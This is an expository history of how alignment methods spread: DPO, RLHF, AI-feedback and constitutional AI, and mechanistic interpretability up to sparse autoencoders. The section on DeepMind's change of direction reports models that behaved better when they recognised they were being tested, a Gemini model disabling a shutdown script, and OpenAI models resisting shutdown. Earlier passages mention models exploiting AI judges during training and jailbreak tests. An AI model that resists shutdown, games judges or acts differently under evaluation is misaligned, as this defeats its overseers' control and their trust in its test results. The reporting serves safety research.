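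The team, based at Stanford, found a way to learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They started from the drift-penalised objective, for which mathematicians can write down the ideal model exactly. It takes each output's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Turning this equation round gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

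r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) takes too much computation to calculate because it adds up every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two answers to one question. It cancels out because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to people's choices, much as they would train an ordinary classifier.

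Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied rewards are 0.1 × ln 2 and 0.1 × ln 0.5, a gap of about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that the person would choose the preferred answer. Since the person did choose it, training will widen the gap.

On Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation task, GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the new method's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose the new method's summaries 58% of the time. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters and were far smaller than commercial systems of the time.

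*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2024 that it had used the method, and Meta chose it for Llama 3 later that year.

Direct preference optimisation is a good example of independent research on the agenda, since none of its six authors had belonged to the original team. They still relied on that team's data. One experiment used summary comparisons from OpenAI, and another used 170,000 dialogues released by Anthropic. The method made training cheaper but did not reduce the cost of collecting human judgements.

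### Human feedback in 2026

By 2026 developers had two other common sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, they could often use verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer against a known solution or running a program against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that recent work on open-ended tasks has turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which the reward is the share of criteria the answer meets, so an answer that meets three out of four earns 0.75.

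Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call RLHF the dominant way to align language models with human preferences, and *PaperGym* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as dominant for reasoning. These claims are compatible, because a developer may use RLHF for an assistant's manner and verifiable rewards for its mathematics.

DeepSeek's recent practice suggests that human comparisons are becoming less common even for tasks with no simple check. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses rules and test cases where it can. For other tasks, it has dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human labelling. The language model itself now judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments. DeepSeek still uses a "minimal set" of human annotations and reports better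 performance than before.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, describes training the largest with reinforcement learning on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Its summary of the process includes no stage of human comparisons, though a summary could easily omit one. Two developers who publish unusually full reports are a poor sample of the industry, and the leading American companies may rely more on human feedback.

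AI judges don't remove the weakness that Stiennon and colleagues found in reward models. *PaperGym* warns that a model in training can exploit a judge's blind spots, and that rubrics require several calls to the judge for each answer. The change is also less sudden than it looks. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were already using an AI model to judge harm, although they still used human comparisons to train the assistant to be helpful.

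DeepSeek-V4 keeps the idea of training a model against a judgement of quality that nobody could write as a simple formula, but it drops most of the human comparisons that were the distinctive part of the 2017 method. Whether it counts as further spread depends on how broadly one defines the agenda.

### How much commercial value explains

Commercial value explains work on learning from human feedback after 2022 much better than it explains the earlier work. Christiano and colleagues presented their work as a step towards systems that serve complex human values, and Stiennon and colleagues cited the long-term danger of AI systems pursuing the wrong aims. OpenAI had few commercial reasons to continue after 2019, when a summariser trained on 60,000 human choices mainly copied from its source text. A team motivated by safety kept working on the method long enough to make it useful.

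After that, the commercial case for human feedback was strong. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on requests from OpenAI's users and argued that, for those customers, spending more on alignment would be more cost-effective than training larger models. Meta and Alibaba had none of the agenda's founders on staff to persuade them, but both were building assistants to compete with ChatGPT. DeepSeek's later move to AI judges also fits the commercial explanation, because a company that adopted human comparisons because they got results would naturally replace them once something cheaper worked at least as well.

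But companies could improve an assistant without RLHF. Google trained LaMDA, a conversational model it described in early 2022, using human ratings of single answers and supervised learning, with no reinforcement learning. Other developers tuned models on existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two collections of such tasks, FLAN and T0, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. They also preferred it 73% of the time to a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' examples.

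These results suggest that technical merit played a substantial role in RLHF's spread, since RLHF had beaten several alternatives before Meta and Alibaba adopted it. The tests were not entirely fair, however, because they used the kinds of request that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to handle, and InstructGPT had tens of thousands of ranked prompts that the imitation model lacked. Stiennon and colleagues admitted a similar gap in their study, where they could not afford to spend as much on human-written examples as they had on comparisons. As with constitutional AI, the same preferences also support both the merit and the commercial explanation.

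### What might have happened without the founders

Deployment records show when each company used a method, but not what it would have done without the 2017 paper. Some version of RLHF would probably have emerged anyway. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Böhm and colleagues were also using reinforcement learning to train a summariser, with a reward learned from human ratings, at the same time. Other groups had already used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. None of them worked at OpenAI's scale, so the founders may have sped up the method's adoption in products by years, or by only months.

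The influence of individual founders is just as uncertain. Amodei's move could explain why Anthropic used RLHF so early, but the company might have adopted it within a year regardless, as Meta and Alibaba did after ChatGPT. By then, Meta and Alibaba had a published recipe, public comparison data and a competitor's successful product. All three had arrived within about a year, so the companies' choice doesn't show which of them they needed.

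Companies also rarely publicly describe methods they tried and abandoned. If several developers tried RLHF before 2022 and found it too costly or unstable, their silence would make its adoption look smoother than it was.

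## Constitutional AI and AI feedback outside Anthropic

Anthropic published constitutional AI within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Other developers could adopt four parts of the method: grading answers with an AI model, writing down principles, having a model revise its own answers, and using Anthropic's list of principles. AI grading spread furthest. Several developers also wrote their own principles, but few reused Anthropic's.

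### How the method works

Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful, even with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model generated the rest. The assistant answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

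In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The principle then requires the assistant to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It responds that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. When told to remove such content, it rewrites its answer to advise against hacking and warn of legal trouble. The researchers paired the original question with the revised answer, leaving out the criticism, and trained a fresh model on many such pairs. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

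In the second stage, an AI model replaces the people who compare answers in RLHF. The newly trained model generates two answers to a harmful prompt. A feedback model receives both, along with a principle from a second list of 16, and chooses between them in a multiple-choice format. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If the feedback model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, rescaling them to add up to 1 produces labels of 0.75 and 0.25. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

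The researchers combined 182,831 AI comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning exactly as in RLHF.

For large models, asking directly for a revision worked about as well as asking for a criticism first, and the largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate. Using more principles did not noticeably improve harmlessness scores, although the researchers thought it made the revisions more varied.

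Anthropic did not invent every part of constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues described earlier work on self-criticism, including a 2022 paper from OpenAI, as very similar to the first stage of their method. They also saw a resemblance between their principles and the way Sparrow, a DeepMind prototype, divided harmlessness into separate rules. A later system that uses rules or self-criticism may therefore not have been influenced by Anthropic's work.

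### Google's comparison of AI and human feedback

Anthropic's experiment did not show whether AI labels were as good as human ones, because its new assistant was also trained on revised answers. In addition, the older human labels probably rewarded evasive replies, which the crowdworkers judging the final models were told to mark down.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran a more direct test at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained the same small model with either AI or human comparisons, and people judged the results against a baseline without reinforcement learning.

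| Result | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared outputs from the two methods directly, they preferred the output from AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither result differed significantly from an even split. AI feedback was clearly better only for harmlessness.

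The human labels came from existing OpenAI and Anthropic datasets, so the experiment did not test AI grading against the best human labelling Google could have bought. The AI labels came from a much larger model than the one being trained. That model matched people's choices between summaries 78% of the time, compared with 63% for the smallest version. The order of the answers also strongly affected the smallest version's choices. When the researchers swapped the answers, it chose the same position in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the largest. They reduced this bias by averaging the results from both orders.

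Google adopted Anthropic's AI grading but not its constitution or self-revision. It either asked the model which answer was better or gave it the kind of instructions that human raters receive. Lee and colleagues credited Anthropic with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and none of the 11 authors had worked on Anthropic's paper. This is a clear case of independent spread, although they also cited several other groups that were using language models to generate rewards at about the same time.

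They also tried having a model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a standard version with a grader of the same size. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) moved AI grading further from a general constitution by having a model write a separate weighted rubric for each question, covering the essential facts and common mistakes.

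### Open replications

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) is the closest copy of Anthropic's work, and it includes the parts that Google had left out. The company, which hosts open models and datasets, used Anthropic's example constitution and its public collection of provocative prompts. A 7-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral criticised and revised its own answers to the prompts. Hugging Face then treated each revised answer as preferable to the original and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which removed the need for an AI grader.

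The resulting model avoided undesirable content on all ten test prompts, compared with five for a baseline. With a well-known jailbreak added to the prompts, those numbers fell to five and one. A version trained only on the revisions did equally well, so the preference stage showed no benefit in this small test. Hugging Face also rewrote two principles to produce sarcastic refusals, which took far less work than collecting new human labels.

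Smaller efforts followed. *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face* (2025) recommends Hugging Face's published recipes to people with a single graphics processor. Nvidia engineers wrote code to add Bai and colleagues' method to the company's NeMo-Aligner library. The blog post *Constitutional AI from Base Models* estimates that a replication with 10,000 comparisons would cost $500–600 and a full-scale one more than $8,000.

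Constitutional AI does not always work well on small models. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested self-criticism on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after removing their tendency to refuse. All four produced less harmful answers, but the improvement varied widely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which training Llama 3-8B on its own revisions led to model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when models train on generated text.

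### OpenAI's rules and policies

OpenAI combined AI grading with much more detailed instructions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided the company's policies into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a refusal includes a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. A weighted sum of these probabilities is then added to the usual reward for helpfulness:

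Total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is the probability for each statement and w is its weight. If the weights were 0.5 for an apology and −1 for criticising the user, an answer with a helpfulness reward of 1 and respective probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 1 + 0.45 − 0.8 = 0.65. The researchers fitted the actual weights to synthetic examples and labelled only 518 answers by hand.

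On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the model trained with rules scored 97.1 and the model trained on human feedback scored 91.7. But the human-feedback model was a weak baseline, because it refused too many safe requests and scored below a model trained only to be helpful, which scored 95.8.

Mu and colleagues called constitutional AI the most prominent method of AI feedback, but objected that principles such as choosing the less harmful response left too much to the grader's judgment. Their use of AI grading was at least partly a response to Anthropic's paper, but they compared their own rules to those of DeepMind's Sparrow, which were more similar to theirs than Anthropic's principles were.

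OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for models that reason before they answer. Researchers put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. They then remove the policy and train the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the policies to grade its answers.

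OpenAI contrasted deliberative alignment with constitutional AI, in which the principles help produce the training data but the trained model never learns their text. The essay *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* instead describes OpenAI's method as constitutional AI plus chain of thought (written-out reasoning). The two methods do differ in the way OpenAI describes, but their first stages are similar. In both, a model writes better answers with the rules in its prompt, and developers then train on those answers with the rules removed.

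The resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI's methods derive from Anthropic's. Amelia Glaese, the lead author of DeepMind's Sparrow paper, later co-wrote OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, so she could have brought experience with written rules from DeepMind. Later citations can obscure this possibility. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, lists both OpenAI methods under constitutional AI. Someone relying on that paper would trace them to Anthropic, despite Mu and colleagues' comparison with Sparrow.

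### DeepSeek and later models

DeepSeek was clearer about its source. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company said it used "the constitutional AI approach", cited Bai and colleagues, and used the model's own votes as feedback. It did not say there what its constitution contained. The votes are a form of AI grading, but the term "constitutional AI" alone does not show how closely DeepSeek followed the rest of the method.

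Some later developers focused more on who writes the principles. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model intended for "sovereign AI", puts constitutional AI at the core of the project. The model's developers avoided commercial constitutions because companies can change them, and used one from the Public AI project, which invites public contributions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* says that Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, followed principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, and describes this approach as similar to Anthropic's.

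| Adopter | Part taken | Source of the principles | Link to Anthropic's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | AI grading | Ordinary rating instructions | Credits it with introducing RLAIF |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Written principles and self-revision | Anthropic's example constitution | Direct replication |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards, 2024 | AI grading and written rules | OpenAI's policies | Cites it, but compares the rules to Sparrow's |
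| OpenAI's deliberative alignment, 2024 | AI grading and written policies | OpenAI's policies | Presents itself as a departure |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | AI grading | Not specified | Names and cites the method |
| Apertus | Written principles | Swiss constitutional values | Others describe it as similar |
| Thomson, 2026 | Written principles | Public AI's constitution | Names the method as its core |

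In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons that make a model follow a constitution. The add-ons improved resistance to jailbreaks even though the training data contained no harmful requests. However, Lowet was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the work is not independent of the company.

### Why AI grading spread further than the constitution

Lee and colleagues estimated that grading one comparison cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human, excluding the cost of training annotators. At those prices, grading as many comparisons as Anthropic generated about harm would cost about $11,000 with GPT-4 and $122,000 with people.

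The method was also easy to adopt. Anthropic published its principles, its prompts and every stage of the method, and a company that already used RLHF only had to change the source of its comparisons. Hugging Face benefited directly from this material, although it had to write new demonstrations for its smaller model. Google needed much less of it because its graders used ordinary rating instructions.

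Better models also helped AI feedback spread. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the smallest grader judged 44% of statements correctly, and the largest judged 94% correctly. As graders improved, other companies would probably have tried them even without Anthropic's paper, since AI feedback would still have had its cost advantage. The paper may have made the method spread sooner.

Developers had less reason to copy the constitution itself. Bai and colleagues had chosen the original principles informally for research and wanted a wider group of people to revise them. Companies also have their own policies on what a product should refuse. A developer without such policies could use AI to generate some. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), the best safety judgements came from models using AI-written rules.

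Anthropic's later versions changed the constitution's text more than they changed other developers' reasons for copying it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the 2023 constitution borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the *Collective Constitutional AI* experiment used public input to try to make the choice of principles less arbitrary. Thomson's developers also wanted a less arbitrary choice, but they chose another project's text.

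Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced *Claude's Constitution*, a longer document that explains the company's reasons as well as its intentions. Anyone may reuse it without permission, but it is written mainly for Claude and describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, so another developer would have to rewrite much of it. The licence does not require credit, so a company could also borrow passages without leaving any public trace.

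## How mechanistic interpretability became a field

Companies adopted training on human and AI feedback largely because it improved their products. Mechanistic interpretability had no similar commercial demand at first, and it grew through essays, forum posts, reading groups and workshops. Much of the evidence for this history comes from participants, who know it well but often have a stake in how it is told.

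### The circuits thread

Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah's group at OpenAI published a series of short articles in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. Most of them examined InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group could study them one at a time.

In the opening essay, Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and that each corresponds to a neuron or a combination of neurons. The second was that the connections between features form circuits, which carry out algorithms that people can read. The third was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

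Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different orientation. Each neuron receives signals from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Detectors with a similar orientation excite it when they lie along the curve, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The researchers tested this explanation by building artificial detectors with weights set by hand, which behaved much like the originals.

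The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal, since it consisted of a few simple features that had turned up in several image models. The essay also described a serious obstacle, which was that a single neuron can have several meanings. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the connection between them could represent any of 25 relationships. Sparse autoencoders were a later attempt to solve this problem.

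Researchers could test claims about small circuits, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wrote at the time that Olah and colleagues had made concrete claims that a field might be built on.

Distill also used the thread's open Slack channel to offer small projects to newcomers. Even so, six of the thread's nine listed authors had co-written its opening essay. The list leaves out readers who learned from the channel without publishing, but it suggests that the open invitation did not quickly produce many outside researchers.

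Several members of the group then moved to Anthropic, where they switched from image models to language models in 2021. Olah and Shan Carter, who co-wrote the opening essay with him, were still recruiting there in 2024, when they described the field in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* as small but fast-growing. As with RLHF, the first new employer to take up the agenda had hired its originators.

### Induction heads

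The Anthropic group's best-known early result was a circuit that continues repeated patterns. Language models process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and use components called attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how two of these heads work together.

Suppose a model is given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word. The first head has already marked each token with the token before it, so "sat" is marked with "cat". At the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, finds "sat" by this mark and makes the model more likely to predict it. A model with one layer cannot form this circuit, because the induction head needs the output of the first head.

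Olsson and colleagues suspected that a looser version of the circuit, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, explained most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as a model's tendency to predict better as it reads further into a text, and measured it by the fall in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. The ability developed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at about the time induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different point in training, in-context learning improved at that point instead.

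"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covered 34 models and more than 50,000 experiments that each disabled one attention head. It gave strong causal evidence that induction heads were responsible for most in-context learning in small models with only attention layers, but only correlational evidence for large models.

The discovery of induction heads interested researchers who already studied language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, earlier work had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, whereas this result explained how two heads interacted. It was also easy to reproduce, since researchers could look for induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. Bau Lab, an academic research group, later wrote a teaching chapter on the two-head circuit.

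### Guides and a list of 200 problems

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, did much to bring in newcomers after leaving Anthropic. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he spent three hours explaining the earlier paper that introduced induction heads. He and Charles Frye, a machine-learning teacher, then recorded *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* for people who had not read that paper.

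Around the end of 2022, Nanda began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of forum posts with a separate guide to getting started. He graded the problems from A to D. A beginner with some preparation might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months, and a D problem needed substantial planning before work could begin.

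One A-grade problem was to train a small model to sort lists of numbers and work out how it did so. This suited a beginner because the correct output was always known, the model did only one thing, and training it took little compute.

One problem for newcomers built on a published circuit in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands someone a drink, the model predicts that the recipient is Mary. Researchers had traced this prediction to 26 attention heads. The newcomer had to find out whether similar models trained at Stanford used the same circuit, and could reuse nearly all the original code and compare the results with the published analysis.

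Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, put the problems into a shared document. In *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, he explained that he wanted people to find projects and collaborators and avoid duplicating work. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* became a rough record of which problems people tried:

| Group of problems | Number | Linked to some work | Claimed, with no work linked |
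|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner problems on algorithms, such as sorting | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 6 | 5 |
| Very small language models | 23 | 0 | 1 |

The entries suggest that newcomers preferred problems with a clear end point. They include a hackathon project, university coursework and a project for an introductory AI safety course. However, the linked work ranges from research papers to notebooks, and people may have finished projects without adding them.

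Many such projects were mainly a way to learn, so the number of attempts overstates the number of new findings. Nanda told readers that a failed project was still a success if they had gained skills from it. In July 2024 he called the list outdated and stopped recommending it as a source of problems, but a newcomer still claimed a problem from it in May 2025.

Newcomers had other help at about the same time. Nanda released TransformerLens, a code library for examining language models, and the MATS fellowship was already running. Newcomers could also join a reading group on Discord and discuss open-source work on Slack. ChatGPT came out within weeks of the problem list and made language models a far more popular subject. The timing fits the idea that guides and problem lists help an agenda spread, but it cannot separate their effect from ChatGPT's.

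### From forums to workshops

Until mid-2023, the new community shared most of its work on forums, chat servers and blogs, or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed publishing at all because they feared the findings would help developers build more dangerous systems. As a result, the work was hard for academics to find.

A workshop at ICML in 2024 made the field more accessible. Its seven organisers included Nanda, Fazl Barez and Mor Geva, a researcher in natural language processing. None of the seven had co-written the 2020 essay. David Bau, Max Tegmark and others started a separate workshop series in New England the same year. By then, people outside the founding team could choose the speakers and the papers to discuss.

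The next major list of problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), came from a much wider group of 29 researchers at more than a dozen organisations, including Apollo Research, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. None had co-written the 2020 essay. The group still fails the strict test of independence because some members worked at Anthropic, Olah's employer.

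Nanda's list divided the work into projects that one person could start without much experience, and graded them by difficulty. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) covers what the whole field needs: better concepts and methods, ways to apply them to particular goals, and answers to social as well as technical problems. It would have been less helpful to a beginner choosing a first project, but more useful to an established researcher or a funder who wanted to know where the field was stuck.

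### The older community

Mechanistic interpretability looked newer than it was because Olah's group began with image models. Studying circuits was a real change of method in computer vision, where the dominant way to explain a network was to highlight the pixels that most affected its answer. Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from these saliency maps.

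Language researchers had been using a wider range of methods. They examined individual neurons and attention heads, and trained probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity contains information such as a word's part of speech. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main conference in their field added an interpretability track in 2020. By the time Olah's programme moved to language, these researchers already had their own methods and meetings.

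Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints from this older community. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant research. Others joked that the newcomers were reinventing probing. The reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily miss the earlier research.

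Activation patching is an example of how confused the credit became. In this technique, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, then copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other to see whether the output changes. Nanda classified the technique as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but classified the paper itself as non-mechanistic. Two groups had already used the technique in 2020.

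The charge of rediscovery is stronger for probes, which were not new, than for induction heads. Induction heads went beyond earlier accounts of single attention heads, and the older community recognised them as an advance. Saphra and Wiegreffe had a stake in the dispute as researchers in language interpretability, but they credited the newcomers with making the subject more popular.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

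The same two researchers identified two technical and two cultural meanings of the term. Two hypothetical papers show why the difference matters for measuring spread. In the first, language researchers in 2018 use a probe to look for grammar inside a model. In the second, language researchers with no ties to the alignment community identify a circuit in 2024 and confirm it by changing the model's internal activity.

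| Meaning of "mechanistic" | What it covers | 2018 probe | 2024 circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Causal accounts of how internal parts produce an output | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the newer, alignment-linked community | No | No |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI | Yes | Yes |

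Only the narrow technical meaning separates the two papers. The broad meanings include too much, because they cover research that began before Olah named the field. The narrow cultural meaning excludes outsiders who adopt the circuits method, even though they are the best evidence that the method has spread.

### Recruits and relabelled work

Older researchers had practical reasons to adopt the new label. Alexander "Sasha" Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that incoming doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had granted millions of dollars for work on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that many language researchers used the term to signal they were taking part in the newer community's discussions.

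The field grew partly by recruiting people who had not previously studied the insides of models, such as the beginners who claimed problems from Nanda's list. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That is an informal estimate that depends on who counts as a mechanistic interpretability researcher.

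Some researchers joined the field by applying the term "mechanistic interpretability" to much the same work they were already doing. But some established language researchers changed what they studied and began looking for circuits. The agenda did spread to them, although a simple count of newcomers would not show this. A careful study would compare each researcher's methods before and after they adopted the term.

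Publication databases are little help in tracing the field's growth. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that Web of Science listed 3 publications under "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. These totals can cover only a fraction of the field's work. Broader searches returned papers on biology and medicine, where the word "mechanistic" has long been used.

By late 2026, the two communities were at least writing together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. Its 27 authors include Saphra, Geva and Hassan Sajjad, who had studied language models before the merger, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models. The survey's title uses the label whose meaning Saphra had questioned two years earlier.

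Shared authorship of a survey is modest evidence of convergence, since the organisers can invite specialists who otherwise never collaborate. The survey's content is better evidence, because Barez and colleagues describe separate communities coming together under one term and use induction heads as a case study in three chapters. They also count research from the 1980s as part of the field's history. This credits earlier researchers, but it also means that the field's history is no longer the same as the history of how Olah's agenda spread.

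### DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which included Nanda, announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead choose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and use whatever methods worked. The team thought complete understanding was still far off but had found partial understanding useful. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders also contributed to the decision.

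The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model could tell when it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had exposed a flaw in the test without working out the model's full algorithm. The DeepMind team acknowledged that subtracting the pattern might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, but thought this unlikely.

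In another example, a Gemini model working through mathematics problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, without analysing its internals, and suspected that conflicting instructions were confusing it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

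The team now recommended testing progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. For exploratory work without such a task, it suggested setting a time limit, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the findings helped with anything concrete. It also recommended trying simple methods, such as changing the prompt, before more elaborate ones.

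Some critics thought this would discourage important discoveries. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have fared badly if they had needed to. This critic also worried that alignment researchers were settling for small reductions in risk and no longer trying to solve the whole problem. Others replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which could still reduce the danger substantially.

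The team accepted part of this objection, agreeing that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and that some people should continue it. But the team believed that too many researchers already preferred such work because it was intellectually satisfying, though it admitted that it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded.

A long-standing sceptic complained, by contrast, that the failure had been foreseeable and that the community had deferred too much to Olah. The team recognised that proxy tasks also have a weakness. For example, a lie detector might pass a test by catching only explicit admissions of lying, but miss more careful deception.

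### Which version survived

The DeepMind team said that its new approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it did not much care what people called the approach. The work would include using a model's internals without trying to understand them and trying to understand a model from its outputs alone, so a leading interpretability team could now publish papers that did not involve features or circuits.

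The original ambition persists. Barez and colleagues list "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability as two of six current approaches; others cover how models develop during training and how well they can explain themselves. Olah's former series also continues at Anthropic. RSS Parrot's automated *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed lists a July 2026 paper reporting that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can describe and reason with. This is a substantial claim about how a model works, but much narrower than a complete account of its computations.

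The practice of looking inside models, the vocabulary of features and circuits, and a community trained to use them have therefore spread further than the goal of full reverse engineering. DeepMind's decision means the agenda lost one of its major adopters if it is defined by that goal, but the same team is still working on it if it is defined as the use of model internals for safety.

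## Sparse autoencoders: fast adoption and partial retreat

Sparse autoencoders seemed to solve the problem of neurons with several unrelated meanings, but two years later they disappointed DeepMind's interpretability team. By the end of 2024, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and EleutherAI had all worked on the method, but no one had yet compared it thoroughly with simpler methods on practical tasks.

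### Superposition

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across the neurons. The patterns overlap, but they usually remain distinguishable because only a few features are active at a time.

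Suppose that a network's activity at some point consists of only two numbers. It could still represent three features by giving each a different direction:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| Web requests | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Citations | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first number changes with all three features, so nobody could tell what it means by looking at it alone. If the network reads Korean text and the Korean feature has a strength of 2, the activity is (2, 0).

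### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which estimates how strongly each feature in a dictionary is present, and a decoder, which adds those features together to reconstruct the original activity. In the version used by Cunningham and colleagues, the two steps are:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

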